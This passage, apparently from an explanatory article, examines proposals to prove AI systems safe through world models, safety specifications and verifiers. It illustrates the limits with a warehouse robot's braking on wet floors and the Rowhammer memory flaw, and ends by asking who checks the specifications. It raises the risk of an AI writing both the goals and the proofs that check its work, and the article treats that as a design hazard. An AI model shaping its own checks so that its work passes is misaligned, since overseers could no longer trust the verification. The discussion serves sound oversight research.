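Some researchers want to extend this method from software to the effects of powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

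The warehouse robot described earlier has a top speed of 2 metres per second, and its monitor starts braking 2.2 metres from an obstacle. We can prove that it will not hit the obstacle if it slows by 1 metre per second each second. On a wet floor it might slow by only 0.8 metres per second each second. It would then need 2² / (2 × 0.8) = 2.5 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle. The proof is valid, but its assumption about the floor is false in this case.

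Andrew Dickson makes a general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology too complex to model in enough detail. Even with a good model, people would have to measure the state of the world before they could use it. Checking a proof about a physical machine also requires inspecting the machine, whereas anyone can check a proof about code on their own computer.

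Supporters of the framework can reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. The robot's designers could assume only that it slows by at least 0.5 metres per second each second. It would then need up to 4 metres to stop, plus the 0.2 metres it can travel between the monitor's checks, so it would have to start braking 4.2 metres away. The proof would then cover dry floors and most wet ones, but the robot would be more cautious. A model can also include probabilities and lead to an upper limit on the chance of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use, so that it can switch to a safe mode if its surroundings stop matching the model.

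This reply works well for braking distances, where engineers know which quantities matter and can measure them. It is much less convincing for a proposed medicine or a persuasive message, because nobody knows what a cautious but useful model of the human body or human society would contain. A developer could restrict an AI to tasks that can be modeled well, but that would exclude many of the tasks people most want it to do.

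Even proofs about ordinary software depend on a model of the physical computer. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same locations in some memory chips could change data stored nearby, an effect now known as Rowhammer. A program could therefore alter memory it had no permission to write to, although no standard description of the processor's instructions allowed this. Models of processors are still far more accurate than models of most other things, so a sorting function is a much better candidate for proof than an AI that gives medical advice.

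### Who checks the specification?

Even with an accurate world model, someone would have to specify which effects are acceptable. "Do not hit an obstacle" is easy to state, but nobody has a formal definition of harm to a person or a society. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that such specifications are very hard to write and suggest that AI could help.

If AI writes both the specification and the proof, a misunderstanding in one may reappear in the other, and the checker will accept the result. According to Xataka, Swarat Chaudhuri of the AlphaProof Code team told Wired that he does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking exams it wrote itself. In his project, AI models helped draft the specifications and human experts reviewed every one. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation divides the work more strictly. People write the specifications, coding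 agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks the proofs.

Human review is practical for Signal because cryptographers have spent decades defining what a secure conversation is, and because the trusted part is 26,000 lines long. A company that wants to prove its warehouse scheduler correct would have to write its own definition of an acceptable schedule. The definition could require every parcel to appear once and limit the weight each worker lifts in a week. Managers, workers and engineers would all have to understand these rules well enough to notice a missing one, and most of them can't read Lean. An English translation would help, but someone would then have to check that it matches the formal text.
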